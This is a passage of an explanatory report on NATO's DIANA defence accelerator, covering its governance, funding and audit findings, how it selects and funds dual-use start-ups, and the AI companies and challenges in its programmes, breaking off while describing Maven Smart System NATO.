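# NATO DIANA: the alliance's accelerator for dual-use technology, and its work on AI

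## What DIANA is, who runs it and who pays for it

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is a NATO body that helps young companies develop technology with both civilian and military uses. It publishes defence and security problems, which it calls challenges, and invites companies from NATO's 32 member countries (the Allies) to propose solutions. The companies it selects, which it calls innovators, receive money, training and access to laboratories and test sites. The first yearly intake, or cohort, had 44 companies. The cohort that started in January 2026 has 150 and is the largest so far, according to NATO (2026).

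Dual-use technology has both commercial and defence or security uses. Software that spots cracks in photographs of a railway bridge, for instance, might also spot damage to a military runway. NATO's overview, *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025), describes the technologies as focused on civilian markets and says they may also have defence applications. The list of fields that interest DIANA starts with AI and also includes autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology, hypersonic systems, space, new materials, energy and communications networks.

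An accelerator is a programme of a few months that gives a group of young companies a modest sum of money, mentoring, and introductions to investors and customers. Commercial accelerators usually take shares in return, but DIANA does not. Existing universities, research centres and other organisations do most of the teaching and testing, and they apply to join through their national defence ministries. In its press release on the 2026 cohort, DIANA put this network at 16 accelerator sites and more than 200 test centres.

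Allied leaders agreed to launch DIANA at their Brussels summit in June 2021. They hoped it would foster transatlantic cooperation on critical technologies, make it easier for Allied forces to operate together, and draw on innovation from universities and private companies. NATO also gives a defensive reason, which is that adversaries may use the same technologies against the alliance.

### From summit decision to working body

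DIANA's founding charter followed in spring 2022. The International Board of Auditors for NATO dates the charter's approval to 1 April in its *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), but the notes to DIANA's own accounts, in the same document, give March. NATO's leaders endorsed the charter at their Madrid summit in June, and DIANA's board first met in October.

The London office opened on 30 March 2023 at Imperial College's innovation hub, with Britain hosting it in partnership with Estonia (NATO, 2023). DIANA invited companies to apply to three pilot challenges that June, before 1 July 2023, the date it gives for its establishment as a NATO body. On that day its managing director was the only regular NATO official on the staff; everyone else was temporary or on loan from a government. Offices opened in Tallinn in May 2024 and in Halifax, Nova Scotia, in October 2024.

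DIANA had 65 people by the end of 2024, counting contractors and consultants, and about 90 by the summer of 2026. NATO considers DIANA's three-year start-up phase to have ended just before the Hague summit of June 2025. On 29 October 2026 DIANA signed a memorandum with Ukraine, which is not a NATO member, that allows them to develop and test technologies together, according to NATO (2026).

### The chain of authority

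The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest decision-making body, approved DIANA's charter and is the only body that can amend it. Every Ally has a seat on the Council. A Board of Directors, with one representative per Ally, sets DIANA's strategic direction, approves its budget and reports to the Council.

Getting so many governments to agree is difficult because their priorities differ. Michael Williams, a NATO specialist at Syracuse University, said when the board was new that Poland and its neighbours prioritise tanks and artillery, the Baltic states also prioritise cyber defence, and Mediterranean countries focus on the sea, according to DefenseScoop's *Tech leader leaving Pentagon role to chair new NATO innovation accelerator*. The United States named Barbara McQuiston, the subject of that article, as its representative in October 2022, and the other Allies elected her as the first chair.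 Dennis Gyllensporre, a retired Swedish lieutenant general, was elected chair for 2025–2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Gyllensporre new chairman of the board at NATO DIANA*.

The managing director leads the staff, known as the DIANA Executive. NATO's Secretary General picks the managing director, but the managing director answers to the board. The director has more influence over the board than the hierarchy suggests, because the director drafts the two main documents on which the board decides. These are the strategic direction, which the Allies approve every two years, and the annual budget, which DIANA's Finance Committee reviews before the board votes on it.

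Below the managing director, challenge managers turn the strategic direction into specific challenges. NATO DIANA has a challenge manager for maritime operations, for example. Under the charter, a challenge manager may run a programme only if several Allies, or NATO itself, are likely to adopt the results, the programme supports the dual-use aim, and the products have a good chance of selling. The challenge manager issues the call for proposals, runs the selection of companies and later picks those that continue. The managing director also delegates authority over the programme's money to the challenge manager. Governments therefore choose the broad problems and the size of the budget, while individual officials several levels down, at least on paper, choose the companies.

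### Changes at the top

David van Weel, then NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, was DIANA's interim head while it was being set up. Deeph Chana, a physicist by training who co-directed Imperial College's institute for security science and technology, became the first managing director on 2 May 2023 and left in June 2025. Jyoti Hirani-Driver, DIANA's chief operating officer, took over as acting managing director and signed the corrected 2024 accounts in that role.

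Her first spell in the post was short, and James Appathurai, a NATO official who had worked on innovation, hybrid threats and cyber security, took over as interim managing director on 1 July 2025. He promised "more defence, more NATO and more rapid adoption" (Sraders, 2025, *NATO tech accelerator hires new interim managing director amid shakeup*). Appathurai still held the post when DIANA announced its 2026 cohort. Hirani-Driver returned to it at some point after that, and DIANA named her as acting managing director at its Defence & Security Days in 2026. Defence IQ's speaker biography, *Jyoti Hirani-Driver*, lists her in both jobs at once.

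NATO advertised for a permanent successor in the summer of 2026. The vacancy notice, *Managing Director DIANA*, set a deadline of 17 August for applications, scheduled interviews in Brussels for October, and offered a three-year contract with a possible two-year extension. NATO does not appear to have announced an appointment by early December 2026, so Hirani-Driver is probably still in charge. Chana thus remains the only permanent managing director DIANA has had, and he served for about two years.

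It is hard to tell from outside how much this turnover has harmed DIANA. The cohort doubled in size during the same period, from 73 or 74 companies to 150, so the turnover does not appear to have brought its work to a halt. Getting armed forces to adopt what the companies make may be harder, and it heads NATO's list of challenges for the new director. Douglas Lute, a former US ambassador to NATO, raised the same worry to DefenseScoop when DIANA was starting. He said he would be watching its connection to the NATO agency that does most of the contracting on technology.

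### Who pays

All 32 Allies pay for DIANA, in the same proportions as they contribute to NATO's common budgets. Each country's share is based on the size of its economy. NATO DIANA's *Office of the Financial Controller* calls this arrangement joint funding.

The Allies' contributions did not cover DIANA's start-up costs, so it began with an interest-free advance from NATO's military budget, paid through the alliance's operational headquarters, the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE). The largest part was €22 million in 2023, according to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2023 Financial Statements* (2025). DIANA owed €25.3 million at the end of that year. It repaid €15.3 million in 2024, mostly money it had never spent, and still owed just under €10 million.

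That remainder equals DIANA's combined deficit for 2022 and 2023, to within a euro. In effect, DIANA had borrowed its first running costs from the military budget. It billed the Allies for these costs in 2024, and they still owed €5.6 million at the end of that year.

DIANA's expenses grew from €9.4 million in 2023 to €24.5 million in 2024. Its 2024 budget was €30 million, and the Allies let it carry the unspent part forward. For 2025 it called for €50 million, which is also the annual budget Sraders gives. Nearly half of the 2025 money had arrived before the year began.

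DIANA's 2025 accounts are not yet public, so it is unclear whether it managed to spend €50 million that year. NATO cleared the 2023 accounts for release in March 2025 and the 2024 accounts in November 2025, which suggests the 2025 accounts will be released between about now and next spring. The 2026 budget does not appear to be public either.

The 2024 figures give a rough estimate of how much of the money reaches companies. The auditors counted €7.4 million in awards to companies entering the programme, €3 million to ten companies in its follow-on stage, and about €1 million for testing.

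| DIANA in 2024 | € million | Share of expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Awards to 74 companies entering the programme | 7.4 | 30% |
| Awards to 10 companies in the follow-on stage | 3.0 | 12% |
| Awards for testing | about 1.0 | 4% |
| Personnel | 7.7 | 31% |
| Everything else | about 5.4 | 22% |

DIANA's awards to companies in 2024 came to €11.4 million, or about 47% of its expenses. This share is approximate because it compares awards made during the year with expenses in the accounts. If DIANA paid some of the awards only in January 2025, the true share for 2024 would be lower. DIANA also reports in its foreword to the accounts that 73 companies entered the programme, while the auditors counted 74 agreements, a difference of €100,000.

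The share, just under half, may look low for a body meant to support companies because DIANA was opening two offices and hiring most of its staff that year. Part of the remaining money also presumably bought services for the companies, such as training. The share could well rise as DIANA grows. At €100,000 each, the 150 companies in the 2026 cohort would receive €15 million on entry alone, about twice the 2024 figure, and staff numbers have grown much more slowly.

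### What the auditors found

IBAN gave DIANA's accounts for 2023 and 2024 an unqualified opinion, the best available. This means the auditors judged the final accounts fair and came across no sign that DIANA had misused money.

Every year since 2022, auditors have found material errors in the accounts DIANA first submitted, meaning errors large enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. In both 2023 and 2024, the errors involved the loan from the military budget. DIANA put the €22 million in the wrong category of its 2023 cash flow statement. In its 2024 accounts, it recorded about €10 million of new loan money, although it had received none that year. It had to correct and resubmit the accounts both times. It also submitted the first version of the 2023 accounts on 23 May 2024, almost eight weeks after the deadline in NATO's financial regulations.

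DIANA also made smaller mistakes. A currency conversion error understated its cash by about €0.1 million, and one of its attempted corrections was wrong. None of this points to missing money, and NATO's resource planning board noted that resubmissions had been increasing across the alliance. Still, a repeated error about a small organisation's largest debt is a poor sign for its bookkeeping. DIANA agreed with the finding and said it was refining its year-end controls. It has fixed at least one earlier problem. The auditors had criticised its approval of exceptions to competitive bidding in 2023, and they closed that point after checking the 2024 contracts.

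The findings on recruitment are more contested. Under DIANA's own directive, only regular NATO officials may vote on panels that hire regular NATO officials. NATO's auditors reviewed 39 hiring decisions for 2024 and found that four temporary staff had voted on eight panels that led to 14 appointments. In seven cases, a temporary employee or a contractor had approved the panel chair's decision. In three more, a human resources manager had made the appointment alone, although NATO's personnel rules reserve that power for the head of the NATO body.

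DIANA argued mainly that it had no choice, because somebody had to hire the first officials and it had only one official in July 2023. It also cited another of its directives, from June 2023, which allowed the managing director to let temporary staff take on such duties, and said that only regular officials had voted since 1 January 2025. The auditors maintained that the stricter directive prevailed, because the board had approved it and had never approved the June 2023 one.

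The practical argument seems to me*

rit* some weight for the first months and less for late 2024, since DIANA ended that year with 37 regular officials. DIANA could also have asked the Council for an exception to the personnel rules, and the auditors knew of no such request.

The board itself approved some departures from the charter. The charter provides for two deputy directors, one military and one civilian, but in May 2024 the board approved two military deputies, one for Europe and one for North America. The North American post has gone to Paul Peyton, a Canadian major general in Halifax, according to Trident Newspaper's *Canada advances defence innovation through NATO DIANA*. The board also approved a challenge manager on loan from a government, although under the charter DIANA should hire challenge managers directly as NATO officials.

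DIANA replied that it could not have run its 2023 challenges without borrowed and temporary managers and that it would recommend a change to the charter. It did not address the extra deputy. The auditors also found that DIANA had weak checks on how companies spend their awards.

### The NATO Innovation Fund is a separate body

The Allies' contributions provided €32.6 million of the €32.7 million in revenue that DIANA recorded for 2024, and nearly all the rest was currency gains and bank interest. DIANA's grants do not come from the NATO Innovation Fund, a €1 billion venture capital fund that a group of Allies set up at the Madrid summit in 2022, though accounts of DIANA often mention the fund. DefenseScoop, for example, described DIANA's programme as designed to leverage it.

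The fund has its own board and management. Three of its five original partners had left by July 2025, and in March 2026 its chair announced the appointment of Ari Kristinn Jónsson, the former head of an Icelandic technology company, as president (NATO Innovation Fund, 2026). DIANA gives companies money without taking a stake in them, while the fund invests as venture capitalists do, over 15 years, in the hope of a return.

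The fund's one link to DIANA is that it gives priority to companies that have been through DIANA and have their headquarters in a country that pays into the fund. Only 24 Allies pay into it. The United States, Canada and France are among the eight that do not, so a company based in any of them can win a place and a grant at DIANA but does not get priority for investment afterwards.

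## How a company moves from a challenge to military use

MyLanguage, a California company, makes a speech translator that works without an internet connection. It answered a DIANA challenge on data and information security in 2024, joined the 2025 cohort and worked with an accelerator in Boston for six months. By December 2025, the British defence ministry's J-Hub Medical was trying out the translator under a contract DIANA had awarded on Britain's behalf, according to NATO DIANA (2025). Most of the roughly 270 companies DIANA has admitted have not reached this stage.

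### From Allied priorities to a challenge

The process starts when the Allies' representatives on DIANA's board choose priorities. In December 2022 they chose energy resilience, secure information sharing, and sensing and surveillance for the following year, according to NATO. DIANA's staff then gather more specific needs from people across NATO and write challenges around them, according to a Latvian Ministry of Defence (2023) briefing for companies. The three priorities became the three pilot challenges, with the one on sensing narrowed to undersea sensing (Sprenger, 2023, *NATO picks first flock of startup pitches in push for fresh tech*).

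DIANA set five challenges for the 2025 cohort, ten for 2026 and six for 2027. Applications for the 2027 cohort closed on 3 July 2026, and the programme starts in January, according to NATO DIANA (2026).

According to NATO DIANA's *FAQ*, a company can apply if its main place of business is in a NATO country and nationals of NATO countries control it and own most of it. Universities and non-profit groups cannot apply. The product must have reached at least level 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which roughly means that it works in a laboratory.

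DIANA aims mainly at small firms with little experience of defence, but it also accepts others. Fossa Systems, a Spanish satellite company in the 2026 cohort, already earns about 80% of its revenue from defence, according to Science|Business' *Innovators hope Nato's Diana scheme will open doors*. The company joined DIANA to develop a newer product, still in testing, that locates sources of radio jamming.

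### How DIANA chooses companies

Applicants submit a short proposal and a long one. Evaluators first score the short one on technical points, such as how well it fits the challenge and whether the product has both civilian and military uses. If it passes, they score the long one, which also covers military relevance, commercial prospects and the company's resources. The remaining companies present their products online to a panel of a DIANA challenge manager and specialists in technology, defence and business, according to NATO DIANA.

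DIANA's *How to build a strong application for NATO DIANA's Challenge Call* (2026) advises applicants to start with the problem and explain who would use the product, where and under what constraints. Civilian sales help an application because they show that the company can deliver.

At the end of the first six months, DIANA picks a few companies for a follow-on stage called Mission Track (formerly Phase 2). The table shows how many companies got through each selection.

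| Cohort | Proposals | Companies selected | Share of proposals | Companies advanced | Share of cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (pilot) | not available | 44 | – | 10 | 23% |
| 2025 | over 2,600 | 72–74 | about 2.8% | 14 | about 19% |
| 2026 | over 3,600 | 150 | about 4.1% | 15 | 10% |

The 2025 range covers the different counts in the accounts and the audit, as well as the figure of 72 that NATO DIANA (2025) gave when it announced the 14 companies that would advance. The 2026 rate uses the exact figure of 3,680 proposals from the British government's *The UK Accelerator welcomes eight companies into the 2026 NATO DIANA Programme* (2025).

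A proposal had a somewhat better chance of acceptance in 2026 than in 2025, because DIANA doubled the number of places while proposals rose by about 40%. But the follow-on stage, which costs more, has barely grown, so a company that entered in 2026 had less than half the pilot cohort's chance of advancing. Money may be one reason the follow-on stage has grown so little. Another may be that too few armed forces are interested in particular products, since DIANA uses that interest to decide who advances.

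Three countries account for almost half of the companies in DIANA's 2026 cohort, with 27 from Britain, 24 from the United States and 22 from Canada.

### The first six months

Selected companies sign a framework agreement, which makes them DIANA innovators, and another agreement for Phase 1. DIANA then pays each company a lump sum of €100,000 before the programme starts, according to NATO DIANA's *DIANA Accelerator Programme*. The companies keep all rights to their inventions. Within a month of the end of Phase 1, they must submit a self-assessment of how far the product, its military application and its commercial prospects have advanced.

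It is unclear whether the €100,000 is a grant. NATO's overview calls it one, and companies signed a "Grant Agreement" in 2024. But Thomas McSorley, DIANA's general counsel, told an audience in Eindhoven, "We are a contracting agency" (Innovation Origins, 2025, *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability*). He argued that a contract makes a young company a NATO supplier from its first day, which gives it a clearer route to later sales.

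DIANA assigns each company to one of 16 accelerator sites. Companies do not have to move there, but they make up to six trips to the site or to other DIANA events, and must pay for their travel out of the €100,000. Testnor, a Norwegian company that runs tests in Arctic conditions, told Science|Business that the money would help with travel to its assigned site in London.

Britain's Defence and Security Accelerator, a government body, leads DIANA's London accelerator as part of a consortium called Janus. The other members are the accelerator operator IoT Tribe, the investor Atmos Ventures and a partnership of six universities. In 2026 the London accelerator took eight companies from seven countries, all working on the challenge of operating where an enemy jams or disrupts radio signals. They receive workshops, lectures and mentoring, partly on defence procurement. Britain's defence ministry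 funded the outside partner that helps deliver the programme, according to the British government's *NATO DIANA UK accelerator*. DIANA's own budget therefore does not include all of the network's costs.

### Where companies test their products

A test centre provides equipment, space and technical staff. It may be a laboratory, a simulator or a stretch of open ground. The University Politehnica of Bucharest, for example, offers a driving simulator based on real data, its own datasets for testing, computing power and tools for explaining the output of AI systems, according to its *Test Center* page. Britain's contribution includes a contract with the company QinetiQ that covers 15 military ranges on land, at sea and in the air, according to the government's *NATO DIANA expansion*. Because the centres differ so much in size, the total of more than 200 is a poor guide to how much testing the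 network can handle.

In spring 2023, Finland's defence ministry and VTT, the national technical research centre, began preparing a proposal to join DIANA's network. DIANA's board approved an accelerator and two test centres in Finland about a year later, according to Defence Online (2024). The accelerator is at VTT in Otaniemi, near Helsinki.

JET Connectivity, a British company in the 2026 cohort that makes mobile communications equipment, attended the Finnish accelerator, visited a test centre for 5G and 6G networks, and worked with mentors from the Finnish Defence Forces. Its commercial director said this had moved its product plans forward (Wired-Gov, 2026, *A UK Perspective on NATO DIANA's Mission Track Programme*). The company has an interest in praising a programme that had just selected it for more money, but the visits are a concrete example of how the network operates.

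NATO reported more than 20 accelerator sites in June 2025, while DIANA now counts 16 "activated" ones. The figures probably differ because some approved sites are not currently running the programme.

Test centres charge fees, and companies compete for extra money to cover them. DIANA calls this money TEVV funding, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which means checking that a product works, meets its specification and suits its intended use. A TEVV Grant Committee oversees the awards under a procedure that DIANA's board approved.

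The company and DIANA first agree on a list of tests and a price. DIANA pays the full amount within 30 days. Within 30 days of finishing the tests, the company must submit a report and proof that it has paid for them. The committee can demand the money back if the company did not carry out the tests or if the test centre does not confirm them. The Phase 1 agreement describes money for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) as a reimbursement of costs, but the TEVV agreement provides for payment in advance.

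### Mission Track

The charter gives challenge managers the task of choosing companies for Mission Track. In 2026, DIANA looked for companies with strong interest from defence customers and a good match with what Allied forces need. It announced the first five, including JET Connectivity, in May and described them as the most likely to benefit from immediate help (NATO DIANA, 2026). Ten more started in August.

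Mission Track lasts five to seven months and focuses on getting armed forces to adopt the product. DIANA advertised "up to" €300,000 for each company in 2026, but when it announced the full group in September, it listed the amount as €300,000, the same as in the two previous years (NATO DIANA, 2026). The total for 15 companies is €4.5 million, less than a third of what DIANA pays the whole cohort on entry.

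Albon (2024) reported in *NATO shepherds 10 firms whose tech could help the alliance* that ten pilot companies advanced in September 2024. DIANA paid each company €150,000 at the start and another €150,000 after 1 December if the company had met agreed milestones. Companies also had to submit regular progress reports to an assigned DIANA official.

### What the auditors found about the payments

In its report on the 2024 accounts, NATO's audit board criticised how DIANA tracks this money. DIANA had paid companies in advance under both the Phase 1 and Phase 2 agreements without asking them to justify their spending or submit financial reports. Its staff followed the companies' technical progress but did not check their spending. Neither agreement had an audit clause, which would have given DIANA the right to inspect a company's books.

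The finding on TEVV money is more serious because DIANA did not follow its own rules. The board's procedure required a report on how each company had used the funds, and the agreements required proof of payment. The only financial evidence in the files was the companies' own invoices to DIANA, for exactly the amounts in their agreements. There were no invoices from test centres and no proof that anyone had paid them. The companies' invoices repeated the agreed price, so DIANA could not tell from them whether the tests had cost less.

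The auditors warned that the arrangements raised the risk of mismanagement or fraud, and said the arrangements did not fully comply with NATO's financial regulations, but they did not report any misuse. They recommended interim and final financial reports, checks of companies' records, payment in instalments, and invoices or proof of payment from test centres. They also asked DIANA to consider an audit clause.

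DIANA agreed with the recommendations, with some reservations. It promised to require financial reports in future agreements, to review them as part of its monitoring, and to make a company's status as an innovator depend on submitting them. The requirements would be stricter in Phase 2. DIANA still pays the whole €100,000 in advance. It refused to split the payment into instalments because companies spend it mainly on taking part in the programme, and it already tracks participation and can exclude companies that don't take part.

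That argument is reasonable for Phase 1, because the sums are small and a young company that had to wait for its money might struggle to take part. DIANA's answer on testing is weaker. It said it had accepted companies' own invoices only when it had also received and accepted a test report, but such a report shows that a test took place, not what it cost. DIANA agreed with the recommendation, but in its reply it did not explicitly promise to collect test centres' invoices, and it did not mention the audit clause. The audit of the 2025 accounts may give the first evidence of whether its practice has changed.

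### Finding a military buyer

No Ally has to buy anything from DIANA's companies. DIANA encourages purchases mainly through its Rapid Adoption Service, which lets it award contracts on behalf of an Ally or a NATO body. The buyer joins an opt-in programme, helps write a specification and pays for a prototype. If the prototype works, the buyer can order the product without holding another competition.

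DIANA's lawyers and commercial staff worked out the specification for MyLanguage with J-Hub Medical and Commercial X, another British defence team. MyLanguage is meant to let medics talk to patients in 23 languages in places where they have no interpreter or cannot use a network. According to Innovation Origins, there were five opt-in programmes by November 2025.

Skipping the second competition saves time, but it also means that DIANA's original choice of companies affects more than who receives €100,000. A company that DIANA chose may later be able to sell to an Ally without competing against the companies that DIANA rejected.

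At the Hague summit in June 2025, NATO's leaders endorsed a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months. More than a year passed between the challenge that MyLanguage answered and the start of its British trial, and any large order would take longer.

DIANA has also added a shorter route for products that are nearly ready, called Dynamic Challenges, which it can launch at any time of year to meet urgent needs. Companies selected this way skip the accelerator. The first Dynamic Challenge of 2026, on military decision-making, offered the usual €100,000 but required companies to spend it demonstrating their software to NATO's operational command. There is no Mission Track afterwards, though the companies can win contracts through the Rapid Adoption Service.

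### How many products reach armed forces

DIANA's broadest figure for results is that more than 25 innovators have had their technologies adopted by nations or tested in operational environments (NATO DIANA, 2026, *Kicking Off NATO DIANA's 2026 Programme*). That would be a little over a fifth of the companies in the first two cohorts. But the figure counts adoption and testing together, so a navy that buys a fleet of underwater vehicles and an army that tries out a radio for a week would each add one to the total. DIANA's record would be much easier to judge if the organisation published the number and value of purchases separately.

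Lobster Robotics won a contract from the Dutch defence ministry for its Scout underwater vehicles after going through DIANA, and has worked closely with the Estonian navy, according to DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA* (2025). McSorley said several companies from the first cohort had won major contracts or opened new production facilities, and one had received investment from the NATO Innovation Fund.

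He also said that the companies' defence revenues had risen by 29% in a year. This is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much of the rise DIANA caused. European defence spending was growing quickly at the time, and DIANA selects companies partly for their commercial prospects, so many of them would probably have grown anyway. A comparison with companies that narrowly missed selection would be more convincing, and DIANA could probably make one because it has thousands of rejected proposals on file.

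Appathurai, then DIANA's interim head, told DSEI Gateway that his measures of success included how quickly companies win contracts, progress in technical readiness, and DIANA's reputation as the first place to go for defence innovation. Contracts are the best of these measures, because a product can mature and DIANA can become better known without any armed force using the product.

Little outside criticism of DIANA has been published. DSEI Gateway reported that critics thought DIANA had not brought enough new technology to market and into users' hands, but it did not name the critics or give figures. DIANA's own officials raise the same concern more often than any other. McSorley said the technology and the money were available and that the hard part was "connecting supply and demand". He also warned companies against expensive demonstrations that lead nowhere.

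Companies tend to value the contacts more than the money, as three told Science|Business before the 2026 programme began. Testnor hoped that NATO's vetting would make customers trust it more. PeK Automotive, a Slovenian maker of farm robots that is developing an unmanned delivery vehicle, wanted to meet investors, because two Slovenian banks had closed its accounts when it started defence work. Fossa's chief executive, Julian Fernandez, was the most cautious. He described DIANA as a first step into the room at NATO, with "a big process once you're inside" before it produces substantial business. These were hopes at the start, so they are little evidence of what the companies eventually got.

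### Investors and Ukraine

On 21 September 2026 DIANA named the first members of its Capital Network, a group of screened investors who get early access to its companies. The members include the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada, the European investor Expeditions and the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin (BetaKit, 2026, *BDC is Canada's sole entrant in investor network for NATO defence accelerator*). According to Disrupts' *NATO DIANA launches 24-investor Capital Network for dual-use deep-tech*, the network launched with 24 investors.

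Members of DIANA's investor network must have their headquarters in a NATO country, pass DIANA's checks and sign a set of investment principles. In return, they receive introductions to companies and briefings from defence ministries. DIANA wants to keep hostile investors away from sensitive technology, according to its page on the network, *Trusted capital for dual-use innovation across the Alliance*. The published conditions do not require members to invest a particular amount.

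The network could be most useful to companies in countries outside the NATO Innovation Fund, such as the 46 American and Canadian companies in the 2026 cohort. Canada began talks in July 2026 on joining a subdivision of the fund, according to BetaKit. It is too early to tell whether the network will lead to investments that companies would not have found on their own.

DIANA's October 2026 memorandum with Ukraine is its first with a NATO partner country. DIANA will help Ukrainian companies understand NATO's requirements, look for test sites and deal with obstacles to expanding production, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation* (2026). NATO described the arrangement as reciprocal, and Hirani-Driver said the alliance had "an enormous amount to learn from Ukraine".

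Unlike most of DIANA's companies, Ukrainian companies have experience of changing a product during a war while soldiers are using it. But DIANA's challenges have been open only to companies based in NATO countries and controlled by those countries' nationals, and the announced terms do not appear to change this. For now, Ukrainian companies will probably get advice and access to testing, but not places in a cohort or the €100,000.

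## The AI companies and challenges in DIANA's programmes

DIANA's yearly challenges describe a problem and let companies choose the technology. None of the 24 challenge titles from the pilot to the 2027 cohort mentions AI, although AI is first on NATO's list of fields that interest DIANA and some companies in the programme build their products around it. In April 2026 DIANA opened a separate challenge that explicitly called for AI. It chose ten companies to show how their software could improve Maven Smart System NATO, an AI-enabled platform that NATO's operational command uses for planning and targeting.

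### The yearly challenges

| Cohort | Challenges |
|---|---|
| 2024 (pilot) | Energy resilience; secure information sharing; undersea sensing and surveillance |
| 2025 | Energy and power; data and information security; sensing and surveillance; human health and performance; critical infrastructure and logistics |
| 2026 | Data-assisted decision making; autonomy and unmanned systems; resilient space operations; maritime operations; operations in extreme environments; critical infrastructure and logistics; human resilience and biotechnologies; contested electromagnetic environments; advanced communication technologies; energy and power |
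| 2027 | Multidomain sensing and advanced data processing for intelligence and surveillance; multidomain autonomy of uncrewed systems; scalable and adaptable countermeasures for air defence; responsive logistics; operational resilience in contested environments; human survivability |

The pilot challenges allowed AI but did not require it. For undersea sensing, DIANA wanted ways to monitor a harbour-sized area continuously and new methods of combining the data, according to NATO DIANA's *Snapshots of the Current Cohort* (2024). For energy resilience, it wanted power systems that a small team could set up quickly after a disaster or an attack, including "intelligent" power management. A company could answer either challenge with machine learning, or with a better sonar or battery. The information-sharing challenge was mostly about encryption and control over who can read the data.

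The 2025 challenges were similar. DIANA's examples for data security included quantum cryptography, blockchain and biometrics, according to its *Fact-check*. DIANA still accepted an AI company, Factiverse AI, which works on countering misinformation.

The 2026 challenges on data-assisted decision making and on autonomy and unmanned systems came closer to requiring AI. A drone that has lost both its satellite navigation and its radio link must navigate and react to what it encounters without a pilot, which is hard to do without some form of AI. The 2027 challenges on uncrewed systems and on data processing for surveillance continue both lines of work.

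DIANA leaves AI out of its challenge titles on purpose, or at least because of a general policy. It wrote the 2026 challenges to be "as technologically agnostic and non-prescriptive as possible", according to Digital Nova Scotia's *DIANA’s Launches 2026 Challenges* (2025), so that companies could propose methods its staff had not considered.

DIANA does not appear to have announced its 2027 cohort as of 5 December 2026. It announced the previous cohort on 10 December 2025, and the new programme starts in January, so the announcement will probably come soon.

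### How many of the companies use AI

By a rough count, six of DIANA's factsheets on the 44 pilot companies mention AI or machine learning as part of the company's proposal, product or line of business. The companies are aRoboticsCompany, Grayscale AI, Marine Thinking, Neuromorphica, Sotiria Technology and VistaReader. Four worked on undersea sensing, two on information sharing and none on energy.

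This rule leaves out companies whose only link to AI is a staff member's background. It also leaves out GIM Robotics, which is on a list of leading Finnish AI companies, because its factsheet describes the positioning system it sells without mentioning AI. The cohort probably has more than six AI companies, since several others make robots or vessels that steer themselves.

There does not seem to be an official count of AI companies in the later cohorts. A DIANA spokesperson told DSEI Gateway that each of the ten challenges for 2026 would have 15 companies, so the two challenges on autonomy and data-assisted decision making would have 30 in total. That total would be a poor estimate of the number of AI companies, because some companies in these two challenges may not use AI, and companies in the other eight may well use it. For example, Arcani, a British company in the autonomy group, detects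 drones by their sound, and DIANA describes its product without mentioning AI.

### What the products do

Sotiria Technology, a Greek company in the pilot cohort, makes an underwater surveillance system called Encephalon. It combines signals from acoustic and magnetic sensors with signals from sensors above the surface to detect intruders near ports, cables or other structures. The system is passive, so it sends out no signals that could give away its position. Sotiria worked with the Portuguese navy at a 2023 exercise.

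AI Verse, a French company in the 2025 cohort, makes images for training other organisations' computer vision models. Such a model learns to recognise a drone from thousands of images in which someone has marked the drone. Real military images are scarce and often secret, and labelling them by hand is slow. AI Verse's software generates artificial scenes and produces images with the labels already attached, according to Numeum's *AI Verse*. The images can imitate those from ordinary cameras, satellites or infrared sensors. Customers can run the software on their own premises, which matters if they handle classified data.

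A model trained only on artificial images may do badly on real ones. AI Verse's partnership with Scaleout, a Swedish company from the same cohort, could help with this problem, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*. Scaleout uses federated learning, in which each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. Armed forces could therefore improve a drone detector with real footage while moving less of it between sites.

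Mantacus, an American company in the 2025 cohort, has a system for detecting weapons hidden under clothing. It uses AI to follow people on video and millimetre-wave radar to scan them, and alerts guards to possible threats from up to 50 metres away. The company intends it for stadiums, airports and military bases, according to NATO DIANA's *Sensing & surveillance* (2025). DIANA paid for part of the testing, which Mantacus did with Fondazione SAFE in Italy. The company says the system is ready for use, but the profile gives no rate of false alarms. Even a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 500 people in a stadium crowd of 50,000.

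NeuralAgent, a German company in the 2026 cohort, makes software for groups of unmanned systems. Each machine runs its own AI agent and exchanges information with the others over a mesh network, in which messages pass from machine to machine without a central hub. The agents divide the work among themselves, so the group can keep working if it loses contact with its operators. In NATO DIANA's *Autonomy & Unmanned Systems* (2026), founder Onur Deniz said DIANA had helped the company test this in realistic military conditions.

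Kelluu, a Finnish company that reached Phase 2 in September 2025, is a borderline case. DIANA calls its airships autonomous but does not mention AI, so Kelluu would not count as an AI company under the rule used for the pilot. The hydrogen-filled airships carry cameras and other sensors over large areas to produce a detailed 3D model, which customers can use to spot wildfires, check power lines or watch a border. They can already stay up for 12 hours in the Arctic. Cowan reported in *NATO's DIANA moves to Phase 2 with focus on rapid adoption* that Kelluu had also tested an airship at a NATO exercise in 2025.

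When DIANA announced the 15 Mission Track companies of 2026, it listed their fields as cybersecurity, biotechnology, communication, uncrewed vehicles, space and maritime defence (NATO DIANA, 2026). The list did not include AI, although some of the companies probably use it, especially those making uncrewed vehicles.

### Maven Smart System NATO

DIANA's one explicit AI challenge centres on Maven Smart System NATO, a software platform that Allied Command Operations uses to bring information from many sources into one place. Allied Command Operations plans and runs NATO's military operations from SHAPE in Belgium. NATO completed its purchase of the platform from the American software company Palantir in March 2025.

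The platform can take in surveillance data, unit reports, logistics records, military equipment specifications and data on an adversary's past behaviour. It can also use weather data, commercial data and social media posts. It builds a digital twin from these sources, a computer model of the real situation that changes as new data arrive. Commanders see the model as a shared map and use it to follow events, plan operations and choose targets.

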